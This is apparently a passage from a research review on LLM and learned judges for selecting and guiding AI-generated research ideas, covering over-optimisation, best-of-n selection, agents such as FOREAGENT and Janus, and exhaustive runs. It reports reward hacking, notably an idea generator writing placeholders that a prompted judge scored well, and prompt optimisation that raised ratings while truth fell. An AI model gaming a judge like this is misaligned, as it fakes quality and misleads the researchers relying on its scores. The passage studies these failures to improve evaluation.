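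A judge's accuracy does not always fall, however. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), a prompted judge scored 25,600 answers from a 1.7-billion-parameter model over 100 training steps. The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the model's true accuracy throughout, so the model never learned to earn undeserved reward. But 100 steps is a short test, and the answers could be checked against a key. Recognising a correct answer is probably much easier than predicting an experiment's result.

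### What happens when a proposer optimises for the judge

Over-optimisation means raising a judge's score until true quality stops rising or starts to fall. In *Janus*, for example, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a judge on variants close to a natural fluorescent protein, then used it to guide a search over more distant ones. The predicted score rose to about 5.6 while the measured fluorescence fell to about 2.9. The normal model can't produce such a fall, because it assumes the judge's correlation with true quality stays the same however far the search goes.

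Yang and Shi (2026), in *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects*, found something similar with research claims. They had language models propose claims about how one design choice changes the effect of another, then checked each claim against NAS-Bench-201 and HPOBench, two benchmarks that already contain results for every allowed neural-network design or setting. They preregistered their main tests.

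In one test, an optimizer rewrote the proposer's instructions to raise the novelty and quality ratings given by Claude Opus 5.5. The ratings rose for all three proposers on both benchmarks, but the share of claims that were true fell by 46% to 68%. The new instructions banned two kinds of claim as too obvious, and those were the kinds most often true. The ban doesn't explain the whole fall, because on HPOBench the share of true claims among the remaining kind also fell, from 80%–96% to 35%–43%. These results come from a single run of the optimizer, so other runs might lower the share of true claims less.

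Training a proposer's parameters can cause similar problems. *Debate as Reward* (2026) describes many forms of reward hacking (raising the score without improving the ideas) by an idea generator trained on a prompted judge's scores. In one, the generator wrote placeholders instead of content. The judge had the abstract of a real paper for reference and apparently filled in the missing parts itself. The researchers responded by changing the judge's prompt and having several models debate each idea.

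*Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact* (2026) reports a more favourable result. It trained a proposer using a learned judge of impact, and three language models rated the proposer's ideas above those of a version trained only on examples. Nobody ran the ideas, so the proposer may just have learned to write what language models rate highly.

### Picking the best idea

Xin and colleagues ran the most direct trial of a learned judge in best-of-n selection. They wrote 60 research topics and had a language model propose seven ideas for each. IdeaReward and three other judges each picked one idea per topic. Two experts then compared IdeaReward's choice with each other judge's choice, without running any of the ideas.

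| IdeaReward against | Share of decided comparisons IdeaReward won | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-20B-Reward, a general reward model | 81.6% | Yes |
| GLM-5.2, prompted | 68.8% | Borderline |
| GPT-5.5, prompted | 63.3% | No |

One language model wrote all seven ideas for a topic, so IdeaReward could not have won by recognising human authors or stronger models. But the shares leave out ties, including topics where both judges picked the same idea, so they overstate how often using IdeaReward would improve the outcome. The evaluation also did not compare IdeaReward's picks with randomly chosen ideas. IdeaReward was trained partly on expert reviews, so expert opinion is a favourable test for it.

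Yang and Shi tested a judge on claims with known answers, although the judge was the same model that proposed them. Claude Sonnet 5.5 drafted 30 claims about NAS-Bench-201 and then, in a separate step, chose ten. It was told to keep claims that it believed but expected other models to doubt. Yang and Shi measured excess truth, the number of true claims minus the number predicted by a panel of other language models. Drafting and then choosing gave 1.77 more excess true claims per ten than asking for ten directly, and the share of true claims rose slightly, from 79% to 83%. Choosing at random from the same drafts was only about as good as asking directly, so the gain came from the model's selection.

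The size of that gain is quite uncertain because the same claims came up in many runs. Accounting for this repetition widens the 90% interval from 1.30–2.25 to 0.38–3.30. Nearly all of the gain over the original direct runs disappears when the ten most influential claims are removed. Selection helped here, while rewriting the instructions to raise a judge's scores did harm, but the two experiments used different judges and goals.

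### Judges inside research agents

Studies with agents offer stronger evidence because the agents run the selected candidates and measure the results. The first two studies below use prompted judges, so they show what a judge can add to an agent but not how well a learned judge transfers.

Zheng and colleagues built FOREAGENT, which writes ten candidate programs at a time. A prompted judge compares them in pairs, with a minimum confidence of 0.7, and the agent runs one. The researchers compared FOREAGENT with a similar agent that had no judge on five scientific tasks. FOREAGENT reached its best performance in about a sixth of the time and considered 3.2 times as many candidates. Its final results beat a larger share of human competitors, by an average of 6%. These averages are imprecise because there were only three runs on each task.

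Foster and colleagues tested their agent on 20 tasks with ten runs each. The prompted judge described earlier raised the average score from 0.684 to 0.711. A second version, which could also run small pilot experiments before choosing, such as training on less data or for fewer steps, reached 0.729. That is about 70% of the way from 0.684 to the idealised score of 0.748.

Five minutes of pilot experiments raised the judge's accuracy on the pairs of old programs described earlier from at most 69% to 78.5%, and four hours raised it to 84.0%. Pilots take GPU time from the main search, so the agent used the five-minute pilots. It still made slower progress at first, but it matched the final score of the agent without a judge about as soon as the first version did.

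These gains are less certain than the averages suggest. On a randomly chosen task, a run with either judge had about a 59% chance of beating a run without one, and the lower ends of the 95% intervals were just above 50%. The pilots raised the average score but not this probability. Still, pilots seem promising for a team whose judge transfers badly, because even a short run provides direct evidence about the new candidates. The pilots were less accurate, though, when they left out the learning-rate schedule or simplified the data augmentation.

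### Revising the judge as results arrive

Liu and colleagues go further by revising their judges during the search. In their system, Janus, the judges are small programs, written by a language model, that predict how good a candidate design will be. Janus uses real results to set the programs' adjustable numbers and to decide which ones to keep. It gives more weight to programs whose recent recommendations worked, and sometimes tests a candidate that no program has ranked. A candidate can become the basis for new ones only after a real test.

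Across five design problems, including fast battery charging and network traffic control, Janus needed an average of 59% fewer real tests to reach 99% of the improvement made by a similar search without judges. The reduction ranged from 17% to 83%.

The revised judges were better at ranking new candidates. On three of the problems, Liu and colleagues compared the original and revised judges on 40 later candidates that neither had learned from. They scored how well each judge's top three matched the true top three, with 1 as a perfect score. The scores rose from 0.688 to 0.970 on the first problem, from 0.000 to 0.694 on the second, and from 0.612 to 0.923 on the third.

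When the researchers turned off revision of the judge programs, the final improvement fell by 13% on the network problem and 34% on an optical design problem. Selecting judges by their rank correlation over all past candidates, instead of mainly by how well they identified the best ones, reduced it by 3% and 38% on the same two problems. With only three runs per setting, the smaller differences may be due to chance.

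The same study also tested a more conventional learned judge, a statistical model that predicted results from numerical summaries of each candidate's code. It learned from the real tests made during the search. On four of the five problems, the search did worse with this judge than with no judge. In the budget example, a judge with no skill does no worse than random choice, but in a longer search it can do harm because each choice also influences what the proposer writes next.

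### Running every idea instead

A team can avoid the judge's errors by running every idea. Si and colleagues did this for the mathematics task described earlier and for training a small language model from scratch. In their evolutionary search, the proposer used the results of earlier ideas to write new ones over ten rounds. The best idea for the mathematics task reached 69.4% accuracy, slightly above the 68.8% that the best student reached in a Stanford course with the same assignment. For the language model, the search cut the training time needed to reach a target from 35.9 to 19.7 minutes, though the best human solution took 2.1 minutes.

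The compute needed depends mainly on the length of a run. For the language-model task, each run used eight GPUs for 25 minutes, so the 800 ideas in one search needed at most about 2,700 GPU-hours. The 60 runs in the budget example need more than that, so a judge would save little compute on a task with runs this short.

Reinforcement learning needed many more runs and worked less well. Each update required 256 runs for the mathematics task and 128 for the language-model task. Over 68 rounds, the language-model runs come to as much as 29,000 GPU-hours. The ideas' average score rose on both tasks, but the best score in each round showed no clear upward trend.

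The proposer had learned to repeat safe ideas. At the start, 51 of the 128 ideas for the language-model task were versions of two simple changes, and by the end 119 of the 128 were. One change alters how the network normalises its internal values, and the other averages parameters from different points in training. Failed code scored zero, and ideas that followed longer reasoning failed more often, so the proposer reasoned less and proposed changes that were easy to program.

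Every reward came from a real run, so a more accurate judge would not have prevented this collapse. The training rewarded a good average, whereas a research team mostly wants one excellent idea. Si and colleagues tried rewarding longer reasoning and penalising similar ideas, but stopped after seeing no clear gains in the first rounds.
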